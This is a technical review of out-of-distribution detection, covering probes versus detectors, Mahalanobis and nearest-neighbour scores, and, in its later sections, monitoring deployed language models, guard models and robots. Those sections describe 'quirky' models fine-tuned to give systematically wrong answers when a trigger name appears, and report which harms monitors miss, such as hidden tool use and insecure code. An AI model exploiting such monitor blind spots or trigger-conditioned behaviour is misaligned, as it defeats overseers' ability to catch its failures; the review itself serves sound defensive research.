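Researchers can tell these failures apart with a probe, a classifier trained on feature vectors labelled as ID or OOD. If the probe does well on new vectors while detectors do badly, the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs. If the probe fails too, the features probably lack it. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, calls the first case a method bottleneck and the second an encoder bottleneck.

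Suppose a backbone gives 1,000 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A probe that has learned which feature matters reaches an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance reaches only 0.56, because random variation in the other 999 features hides the shift, as it did in Ren and colleagues' simulation. Keeping only 32 features, including the shifted one, would raise the Mahalanobis AUROC to about 0.76. But the operator would need outside information to choose them, because the ID data look the same in all 1,000 directions.

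### What ID data cannot settle

If ID and OOD inputs can have the same features, no detector that uses only those features can be perfect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves impossibility theorems for this overlapping case and for some cases without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a stronger result for data without overlap. Even if the number of ID examples is allowed to depend on the distribution, no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs in every such case. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, and a point between two examples may be ID under one distribution and OOD under another.

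Extra assumptions can make reliable detection possible. If every OOD point is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID point, the learner can safely accept anything within τ of a stored example. With enough examples, this covers nearly all ID data. These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data are better behaved.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a single feature. ID values have a mean of 0, OOD values have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the ID mean gives an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring them by the raw value gives 0.92, the best possible. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, scoring by the raw value would give 0.08, and scoring by distance would still give 0.86. An operator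 who doesn't know the direction of the shift therefore has good reason to use the distance, even though it lowers the AUROC somewhat.

### A probe on classifier features

Li and colleagues measured both failures on four networks trained to classify ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two Vision Transformers. The OOD images were new object classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals. For each pairing of network and OOD set, they trained a linear probe, which they call the Oracle, and treated 1 minus its AUROC as irreducible error. On the harder OOD sets, the probe could not clearly separate OOD images from in-distribution ones.

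In a small experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost coincided with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without features that separate cats from dogs, so training did not push it to learn any.

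A linear probe only approximates the best performance possible on a given set of features. If OOD features had the same mean as ID features but twice the spread in every direction, a linear probe would score about 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance would separate the groups almost perfectly in high dimensions. Li and colleagues call the Oracle a proxy, but they also state that no feature-based method can remove the remaining error, which results from a linear probe can't establish.

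To measure how much error comes from directions irrelevant to the shift, researchers applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together for each OOD set. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the probe, so most of the avoidable error there came from irrelevant directions.

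The chosen directions did not transfer. On the smaller Vision Transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of textures, plants and animals much worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only ID data, gave little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD with the Vision Transformers.

Fitting the ID data more closely does not solve this problem either. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 features and moved its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the ID data are spread. With each step, the model fit the ID data worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

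### Larger models and more data

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models of different sizes and pretraining, up to the largest DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the probe improved very slowly with scale, and its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even on the largest model. The best of six detectors scored below the probe on every model. Using OOD data to choose directions closed much of that gap, including on the largest models. Scale therefore reduced both the probe's errors and the detectors' gap to the probe, but didn't eliminate either.

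The detectors also became less alike. On a ResNet-50, four detectors that use the classifier's output accepted between 77% and 82% of the ImageNet-OOD images when they accepted 95% of ID images. On the largest DINOv2, they accepted between 45% and 56%. All four improved, as version (a) of the claim predicts, but the spread between them grew from 5 points to 11.

Some of the benefit of more pretraining data may come from familiarity with the test classes. In a wider comparison of 54 models, MSP improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD when the pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, although accuracy on ImageNet-1K barely changed. This pretraining does make the features better for that test, but the improvement is weak evidence of better detection for classes missing from the pretraining data.

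### Whether the critique applies to self-supervised backbones

Li and colleagues first argue that a classifier discards information that does not help it separate the ID classes. This argument applies only weakly to DINOv3, which was not trained on the ID labels. A backbone trained on over a billion varied images may learn to separate cats from dogs even if the operator's ID data contain only cats. This is consistent with the strong results Barkley and colleagues report on frozen features.

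The argument about irrelevant directions carries over much better, because it does not depend on how the backbone was trained. Any detector fitted to ID data has to weight the directions without information about the shift. A richer representation may even make the weighting harder, since it has more directions irrelevant to any particular shift. Barkley and colleagues' two detectors both lack this information, so their agreement does not show that they capture all the available signal.

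Self-supervised training can also discard information. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider an input made of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and a training task that depends only on x₁. They prove that a representation z which keeps exactly what the task needs has

I(x₂; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, so z reveals nothing about x₂. If the operator's classes differ only in x₂, every detector on z must fail to find a new class. Real networks rarely compress this far, so in practice the result is a warning about what training may remove.

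They tested it by holding out a quarter of the classes in three datasets, one each of facial expressions, car models and food dishes. They trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining images with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image. The table gives AUROCs for the held-out classes, with MSP on a network trained with labels for comparison.

| Held-out classes | Nearest neighbours, SimCLR | Label-free Mahalanobis, SimCLR | MSP, trained with labels |
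|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0.708 |
| Car models | 0.525 | 0.527 | 0.692 |
| Food | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.788 |

On SimCLR features, a local and a global detector scored within about 0.03 of each other on every dataset, and within 0.002 on cars. Both were close to chance on faces and cars. Detection on the same images was much better with features trained with labels, so SimCLR had probably lost most of the relevant information. These were small networks trained on narrow datasets, and a large pretrained backbone should lose less.

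### Effective rank on single-domain data

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on eight datasets that each contain one kind of picture, such as satellite images or slides of colon tissue. They argue that training on class labels squeezes the features into a few directions that separate the classes, so the features no longer show whether an input is the kind of picture the classifier was trained on.

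They measure the squeezing with effective rank. If vᵢ is the ID variance along direction i, and qᵢ is its share of the total variance, the effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, r equals k. If four directions have 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variance, r is about 1.2, because nearly all the variance is in one direction.

The class means of a classifier with C classes differ from the overall mean along at most C − 1 directions. If the features of each class shrink tightly around their mean, as in neural collapse, almost all the variance ends up in those directions. The training objective does nothing to preserve the other directions. If every training image is a satellite picture, for example, features that identify an image as a satellite picture don't help to classify it, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, tends to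 remove them.

A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features had an effective rank close to the number of classes on six of the eight datasets. The table compares effective rank with detection of images from other domains, such as digits and street-view pictures. The detection figures come from *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a nearly identical set-up. In this comparison, FPR@95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD images.

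| ID data | Training classes | Effective rank | FPR@95 on other domains, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 44.2% |

Effective rank alone is a poor guide to how well detection will work on a new dataset. If a low effective rank were the main cause of failure, kidney tissue should be among the worst cases and rocks the best, but the results are nearly the opposite. The datasets also differ in other ways, since the rock set is small and its classifier is only about 67% accurate.

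Training the same network differently gives better evidence. *Beyond the Class Subspace* adds a training objective that makes the classifier's features predict part of a frozen DINOv2's output. Effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, and the average FPR@95 on other domains fell for all eight detectors, from 25.6% to 13.9% with Mahalanobis distance. The added objective also teaches the network about other features of the image, so the higher rank may be a by-product of the improvement.

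### Why distances shrink

*Beyond the Class Subspace* includes a theorem about nearest-neighbour distances. Split each feature vector z into a part along the class directions and a remainder z⊥. Suppose the remainder is small on average, so that E‖z⊥‖² ≤ τ², and that ID and OOD inputs differ by at most about ε along the class directions. The stated bound is

W₁(S(z_ID), S(z_OOD)) ≤ Lε + 4Lτ²

where S is the nearest-neighbour distance and L is at most 1. W₁ is the average amount by which one would have to move the ID scores to turn their distribution into that of the OOD scores. In words, if OOD inputs resemble ID inputs along the class directions and both have little outside them, the two groups get similar distances.

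The proof has three steps. First, removing a small remainder from the features, which leaves only the class directions, changes distances only slightly. Second, the groups nearly match along those directions. Third, by the triangle inequality, moving a point changes its distance to a stored neighbour by at most the distance moved, so small differences in the features produce only small differences in the scores.

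The published bound is too tight, and it doesn't guarantee poor detection. Suppose the ID inputs lie exactly on the class directions and are densely sampled, while the OOD inputs match them along those directions but are offset by 0.1 to one side. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1. The bound is 0.04, but the distances differ by about 0.1. The first step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small. The AUROC in this example is close to 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A small difference hides the shift only if ID scores vary by more than that difference.

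Mahalanobis distance might seem to solve the problem, since it divides by the ID variance and so magnifies deviations in narrow directions. But with a ridge ρ, the part of the score from outside the class directions is at most

‖z⊥ − μ⊥‖² / ρ

where μ⊥ is the same part of the class mean. If the deviation is small compared with the ridge, the score barely changes. On colon tissue, the variance within classes averages about 0.000003 per direction. Without a ridge, a deviation of three standard deviations along such a direction would add 9 to the score. With the ridge of 0.0001 that Barkley and colleagues use, it would add only about 0.3. Shrinkage, which adds a ridge to stabilise the covariance, therefore removes much of the magnification that would have exposed the shift.

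This argument also depends on the sizes of the quantities involved. A smaller ridge keeps more of the signal but adds more noise from badly estimated variances. The measurements also suggest that some signal remains. In 28 of 30 runs on the six datasets with the strongest squeezing, OOD images had more of their features outside the class directions than ID images did. Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 25.6% on other domains, compared with 52.7% for Energy. Yang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the signal is impossible to recover with any scoring rule.

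### The opposite weakness of frozen DINOv2

Frozen features had the opposite problem. The table shows average FPR@95 with class-conditional Mahalanobis distance for images from other domains and for held-out classes from the same dataset.

| Backbone | Other domains | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the ID classes | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the ID classes | 25.55% | 70.12% |

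With frozen DINOv2, an operator could catch 95% of images from other domains while falsely flagging about one in a hundred ID images. Catching 95% of images from unseen classes would mean flagging four in five ID images. Fine-tuning the backbone made it much worse at detecting images from other domains and somewhat better at detecting unseen classes. Whether to fine-tune therefore depends on which shift the operator expects, and in this experiment no detector made up for the wrong decision.

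Frozen DINOv2 features classify ImageNet well, so *Beyond the Class Subspace* overgeneralizes when it attributes the poor result on unseen classes to self-supervised features having no structure that separates classes. That explanation also may not account for the worst single result, an FPR@95 of exactly 100% on colon tissue in every run. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports 67.4% on the same tissue using nearest neighbours on the same frozen backbone, which is still poor but suggests that the features contained some signal that Mahalanobis distance missed.

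The results on other domains may have been good because DINOv2's pretraining data resembled the OOD images. Yang and colleagues therefore added chest X-rays, which they regard as unfamiliar to DINOv2. With colon tissue as ID, the FPR@95 was 0.1%.

### Two reasons for a small gap

Together, the two studies show how the same backbone can make detectors agree for opposite reasons. The table gives average AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. For frozen DINOv2, the two columns cover slightly different sets of datasets, so small differences between the averages mean little.

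| Features | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Detector gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Other domains | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.000 |
| DINOv2, frozen | Unseen classes | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Other domains | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Unseen classes | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.002 |

On frozen features, both detectors identify inputs from other domains almost perfectly but do badly on unseen classes. On the ResNet-50, the gap between the two detectors is smaller on unseen classes, where both do worse. Across all eight detectors on that network, AUROCs range only from 0.704 to 0.737 on unseen classes, compared with 0.808 to 0.912 on other domains. A researcher who looked only at the gaps would conclude that detector choice matters least for detecting unseen classes, even though that task remains unsolved.

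The gap between detectors can be small either because they all detect the shift or because none of them do. AUROCs near 1 suggest the first explanation, and AUROCs near 0.5, as on stomach tissue with CLIP, suggest the second. Papers that report the gap should therefore also report the absolute scores.

The materials benchmark is an extreme case of shared failure. Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors on 264 combinations of task, network and shift, such as withholding all the oxides. Every detector averaged close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.496 to 0.531. A linear probe averaged only 0.543, which suggests that most of these networks had not kept the information needed to detect the shift. In a few settings, however, probes reached almost 1 while the average detector stayed near chance. Yu and colleagues classed two of the five tasks as method bottlenecks, where the features contain the information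 but the detectors miss it. They based this on comparing the probe with the average detector, and neither task qualifies when they compare it with the best one. The networks were small and trained for these tasks, so the results are more useful for learning how to diagnose a failure than for drawing conclusions about large backbones.

Scores well below 1 also occur on very large backbones. On the mislabelled ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the best detector on DINOv3-7B was only 2.8 points ahead of the second best and still accepted nearly two thirds of the OOD images.

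Detectors can also all score poorly because of a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document benchmark that counted memos as OOD although the ID training data included them. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 and nearest neighbours 0.634, because the memos were in fact familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the scores rose to 0.937 and 0.924. A linear probe had scored 1.000 before the correction, so a high probe score alongside weak detector scores does not always mean the detectors are at fault.

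Scores between the extremes are the hardest to interpret. Balachandran found that every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 in a correctly built test with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the unseen class, while a linear probe on the same model's responses to switching off parts of its attention scored 0.882. On the ImageNet-200 tasks, Barkley and colleagues' two detectors scored 0.887 and 0.882 on DINOv3 Large. If a probe on those features also scored about 0.89, the detectors would have extracted nearly everything a linear rule could use, and further progress would probably require a better backbone. If the probe scored 0.99, both detectors would be missing most of the remaining signal, and a different detector could do much better even though these two agree closely.

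## What follows for monitoring deployed models

When monitoring a deployed model, a detector's score has to arrive in time for someone to act on it, and the operator has to pick a threshold. Benchmarks mostly leave out both requirements. Several studies have tested simple and complex detectors in this setting, on language models, robots and medical images.

### A gate before the answer begins

Barkley and colleagues propose using a detector as a gate in front of a language model. The model computes hidden states for every token in the prompt before it generates the first token of its answer. The detector can then score the average of these hidden states, and the operator can refuse the request or send it to a fallback system.

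The gate needs no extra pass through the language model. With Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds on one NVIDIA 4090. Label-free Mahalanobis distance could serve as the gate with less computation, and its AUROC on CLINC150 was almost identical to ReSCOPED's.

Barkley and colleagues also scored unfinished prompts, averaging the hidden states up to each token. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of ID scores and show results for one ID request and one OOD request. The ID request's score fell below the threshold as more words came in, while the OOD request's score stayed above it for most of the request. Two requests are too few to estimate how often the gate would be wrong.

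Scores for the first few tokens were unstable, partly because the detector's ID data are averages over whole requests. If tokens varied independently, an average of 2 tokens would have ten times the variance of an average of 20. Each direction would then add about 10 to the Mahalanobis score instead of 1, so an ordinary request would look far out of distribution. Waiting until the end of the prompt to score it avoids this and adds no delay, since the model has to read the prompt anyway. A monitor that scores text while the model is writing it would probably need a different threshold for each length.

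### Quirky language models

The gate checks for unusual requests. Detecting that the model has begun to answer differently is harder. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of twelve datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors if it contains Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

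They trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct answer, using Alice's easy questions, and fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the probes' outputs. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

The name itself may have made detection too easy. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, detection got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition.

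They then compared Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Both detectors used several kinds of features. Activations are the model's hidden states. Attribution features estimate how much each attention head affects the answer, and probe features estimate how sensitive a probe is to changes inside the network. The table gives average AUROC.

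| Features | Mistral 7B: Mahalanobis | Mistral 7B: LOF | Llama 3.1 8B: Mahalanobis | Llama 3.1 8B: LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | 0.827 | 0.850 | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Probe | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.652 | 0.737 |

The local detector, LOF, is ahead in every row, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 on activations. Even that lead is doubtful for Llama, because its averages include three datasets on which the model had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. Without those three, Mahalanobis is slightly ahead on activations, averaging 0.857 to LOF's 0.843.

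On some datasets the choice of features mattered far more. In one task, Bob judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words like "not". On Mistral's activations, Mahalanobis averaged 0.549 over the layers and LOF averaged 0.522. On attribution features, LOF averaged 0.825, while Mahalanobis stayed at 0.543. Combining the layers' scores raised LOF to 0.957 and Mahalanobis to 0.908, nearly closing the large gap between the local detector (LOF) and the global one (Mahalanobis).

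Almost every detector failed on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the best AUROC was 0.642 on Mistral and 0.572 on Llama. This was partly because over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had "false", so Alice's hard questions were also far from the reference data. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about city populations had a similar one and LOF still reached 0.987 on Mistral. On the same population questions, LOF reached only 0.581 on Llama, which had learned the same quirk.

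Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis and LOF on activations correlated at 0.97. This shows that the two detectors tend to do well on the same datasets. Johnston and colleagues also take it as a sign that the detectors draw the same distinctions, but two detectors can have equal AUROCs and still miss different inputs. The correlation between Mahalanobis on activations and LOF on attribution features was only 0.60.

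Unlabelled data from the test setting helped more than changing the detector. One score gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the reference data. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.852 for the best detector that had only reference data. An operator who keeps logs could do something similar, but not in time to stop the first bad answer.

### Guard models, robots and medical images

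Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, can miss kinds of harm absent from their training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests whether adding an OOD detector helps catch them. The researchers trained guard models on deliberately narrow safety data, then tested them on seven kinds of harm missing from it. To the guard models they added either Mahalanobis distance or perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table gives the shares flagged with Gemma 2 9B. The average covers the seven missing harms and one set of harm similar to the training data.

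| Monitor | Average over eight sets of harm | Jailbreaks | Hidden tool use | Extreme flattery | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 2.8% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 8.5% | 53.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 2.2% | 59.9% | 97.8% |

The two detectors differ by only 1.7 points in average detection of harm (first column). But the Mahalanobis monitor flags nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili, while the perplexity monitor flags about one in nine. An operator with Swahili-speaking users would care much more about this second difference.

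Adding a detector can also take less compute than enlarging the guard model. A guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% over the same eight sets with both detectors, slightly more than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard without them.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitored two robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One of its detectors uses Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's features, with a separate mean and covariance for each position in the planned sequence of actions. The paper also tested two trained detectors in its place, using the same features, and neither was better on average at giving early and accurate warnings. The complete monitor raised the time per decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds on one model and from 77 to 78 on the other.

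In medical imaging, *MaRS* compares nine detectors on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs, using a frozen Small Vision Transformer. The six detectors that use only the features had average AUROCs between 0.816 and 0.860. Nearest neighbours scored 0.838 and Mahalanobis++ scored 0.853. The new detector, which trains a small network and applies Mahalanobis distance to the network's errors, scored highest at 0.860. The three detectors that need a classifier's output scored between 0.558 and 0.574. Using a feature-based detector therefore mattered much more here than which one was used.

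### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them OOD, and the detector catches 95% of those, or 950. If it also flags 30% of the 99,000 ID requests, it raises 29,700 false alarms, and only 3.1% of its alarms are real. A better detector might catch as many OOD requests with a false-alarm rate of 25%. It would raise 24,750 false alarms, so reviewers would have almost 5,000 fewer requests to read, but still only 3.7% of the alarms would be real.

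In general, if a fraction π of requests is OOD, the detector catches a fraction t of them, and it flags a fraction f of ID requests, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.01 and t = 0.95, f has to fall to about 0.96% before half of the alarms are real.

This problem is hard to see from AUROC. If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detectors in this example have AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.95, which would look excellent in a paper. AUROC compares one OOD input with one ID input at a time, so it doesn't reflect how common each kind is, and this service receives 99 ID requests for each OOD one.

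AUROC also doesn't measure where in the ranking the mistakes fall. Detector A is the one with bell-curve score distributions and an AUROC of 0.95. Detector B scores 90% of OOD requests higher than any ID request, and its scores for the remaining 10% have the same distribution as its scores for ID requests. Its AUROC is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 500 | 901 |
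| Share of those alarms that are real | 34% | 48% |
| False alarms when catching 950 OOD requests | about 24,500 | 49,500 |
| Share of those alarms that are real | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Detector B is much better for an operator who can handle only a few alarms, but much worse for one who has to catch nearly everything. Such reversals also occur with real detectors. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small language model, with posts from the forum 4chan as OOD data. Their learned pooling had a higher AUROC than perplexity (0.880 versus 0.651) but a worse FPR@95 (88.3% versus 72.7%).

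### Setting the threshold

An operator with no OOD data can control false alarms by flagging any input that scores above the 99th percentile of ID data, as Barkley and colleagues do. That percentile should come from ID examples that were not used to fit the detector. With Gaussian features, no ridge and twice as many fitting examples as features, new ID inputs get Mahalanobis scores about twice as high as the fitting examples do, because the covariance adapts to the examples used to estimate it. A threshold taken from the fitting examples would then flag practically every new request.

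The 1% also holds only while ordinary traffic resembles the reference data. Mallen and colleagues note this problem in their own set-up, where the reference data are easy questions but the detector should also treat honest answers to hard questions as normal. Suppose the easy questions score around 10, honest answers to hard questions around 50, and dishonest ones around 60. The AUROC between honest and dishonest answers could be close to 1, but a threshold of 15, taken from the easy questions, would flag the honest answers as well as the dishonest ones.

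The Swahili conversations are a measured case of this problem. If 1,000 of the 99,000 ID requests in the example were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis monitor would raise about 984 extra false alarms, roughly doubling the 990 expected at a nominal rate of 1%.

### Choosing a backbone and a first detector

Where an operator can choose the backbone, it makes sense to compare backbones before detectors. On CLINC150, replacing BERT with the largest Qwen3 helped several times as much as changing the detector. The backbones have to be tested, though, because a larger one is not always better. In the *MaRS* experiments, Mahalanobis++ generally got worse from Small to Base backbones. *MaRS* suggests that the covariance estimate may be the cause, which is plausible for the skin photographs, where a 768 × 768 covariance matrix was estimated from 1,535 images.

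The best backbone also depends on the type of shift. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that no single encoder with a nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.94 on all four of its benchmarks. One encoder did very badly at detecting changes of appearance with CIFAR-10 as ID, but was the best at detecting new classes with CIFAR-100 as ID.

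The low-compute global detector is a sensible first choice on whichever backbone performs best. It matched ReSCOPED on the largest backbones that Barkley and colleagues tested, performed comparably to trained detectors on robots, and came within a point of the best detector on medical images. It also gives a baseline that a detector needing more compute has to beat, and sometimes one beats it by a wide margin. On Pythia-160M, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours averaged 0.678 and 0.653 over five OOD sets, while learned pooling averaged 0.867. An operator who had compared only the first two might have concluded that the features were at fault.

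### Testing on the expected shifts

A detector's high average on a public benchmark may come from catching shifts the operator doesn't care about. One detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, and *OpenMIBOOD* attributes much of its success to differences in appearance between scanners and institutions. A hospital that wants to catch an unfamiliar disease on its own scanner would learn little from that score. The domain also matters, because detectors that lead on photographs can rate unfamiliar tissue images as more familiar than familiar ones.

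Message length can inflate a detector's measured performance on text. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adapted a published detector to incoming messages and got an AUROC of 0.919 for spam. When he compared only messages of similar length, it fell to 0.530. The detector had mostly been measuring length, which a spammer can easily change. Other detectors in the same test kept most of their performance, so matching for length changed which one looked best.

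Even a small labelled sample from the deployment domain is worth collecting, since 50 images were enough for Wisell and Sekeh to identify their failing detectors. An operator who has no OOD examples can hold out one kind of ID input, such as one type of request, and check whether the detector flags it as OOD.

### When a second detector helps

Seligmann and colleagues pair Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree, and raise an alarm if either score is too high. Jerky, erratic movement shows up as disagreement between plans, while Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting a robot that keeps repeating the same failed attempt. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for one of the models on two tasks.

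| Task | Mahalanobis | Agreement of plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The pair of detectors did worse on the cups task than the better detector alone. But it did well on both tasks, which is useful because nobody knows before deployment which kind of failure will occur.

A second detector adds false alarms. Two detectors with independent errors and false-alarm rates of 1% together flag 1.99% of ID inputs, or about 1,970 of 99,000 instead of 990. If the overall false-alarm rate is held fixed, a second detector that adds little leads to more missed cases. With Mahalanobis alone, the guard model caught 8.5% of hidden tool use, but adding perplexity at the same overall false-alarm rate cut this to 2.2%. Johnston and colleagues also found that simply combining activation and attribution features brought no improvement. Whether a second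 detector is worth adding therefore depends on checking individual inputs to see if it catches ones the first misses.

### Refitting

A mean and covariance describe one model's features. After a model update, the same request produces a different feature vector, and that vector's distance from the old mean no longer has a clear meaning. The operator then has to run the ID examples through the new model and refit the detector and threshold, which is a reason to keep the examples as well as the statistics. On one robot task, Seligmann and colleagues needed 60 to 67 minutes to extract the features and three more to compute the statistics. The operator should also retest the detector, because changes in the training recipe have reversed the ranking of detectors on networks with the same architecture.

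A detector also needs refitting when ordinary traffic changes, which can take very little data. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the share of Swahili conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average detection of harm stayed at 44.8%.

A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can have this effect. Suppose Swahili text deviates by 1 along a direction in which the reference data have a variance of 0.0001, which adds 1/0.0001 = 10,000 to the score. If one in a thousand reference examples is in Swahili, the variance rises to about 0.0011 and the same deviation adds only about 900. A harmful request in Swahili gets the same reduction, so the guard model has to catch it without much help from the detector. Someone should therefore read flagged inputs before adding them to the reference data.

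### Unusual inputs and harmful ones

An OOD score measures how far an input is from the reference data, not whether it is harmful. The Swahili conversations, for example, were unusual but harmless.

Harmful input can also look ordinary to a detector. Saghir fitted a distance-based detector to normal messages, using nine features that summarise how Qwen3-0.6B's internal state changes from layer to layer. Its AUROC on hate speech was 0.444, so hateful messages tended to get lower anomaly scores than normal ones. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.644 on the same features, so they did contain some information about which messages were hateful.

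Saghir explains the reversal by separating the average squared distance of a group into two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

If normal messages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a single feature, and hateful ones have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the average squared distance from the reference mean is 1 for normal messages and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for hateful ones. The hateful group's centre is farther away, but the group is so compact that most of its members lie close to the reference mean. When Saghir stretched the hateful group's features around their own centre until the two groups' spreads matched, the AUROC rose to 0.545. An operator could not use this fix because it requires knowing which messages are hateful.

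Some failures produce almost no signal that a detector can use. In the guard-model experiments, no combination with perplexity or Mahalanobis distance on Gemma 2 9B caught more than 1.8% of answers containing insecure code. A robot that smoothly stops halfway through a task, or does something other than what it was instructed to do, can have ordinary features and consistent plans, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss it. Other shifts leave no trace in the features. Li and colleagues, for example, found that the features of dogs nearly coincided with those of cats.

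An alarm from an OOD detector is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. Other checks are still useful when the detector raises no alarm. The guard model checks for harm directly, so the researchers kept it and added an OOD detector. For robots, Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a model that uses the camera images to judge whether the task is getting done.
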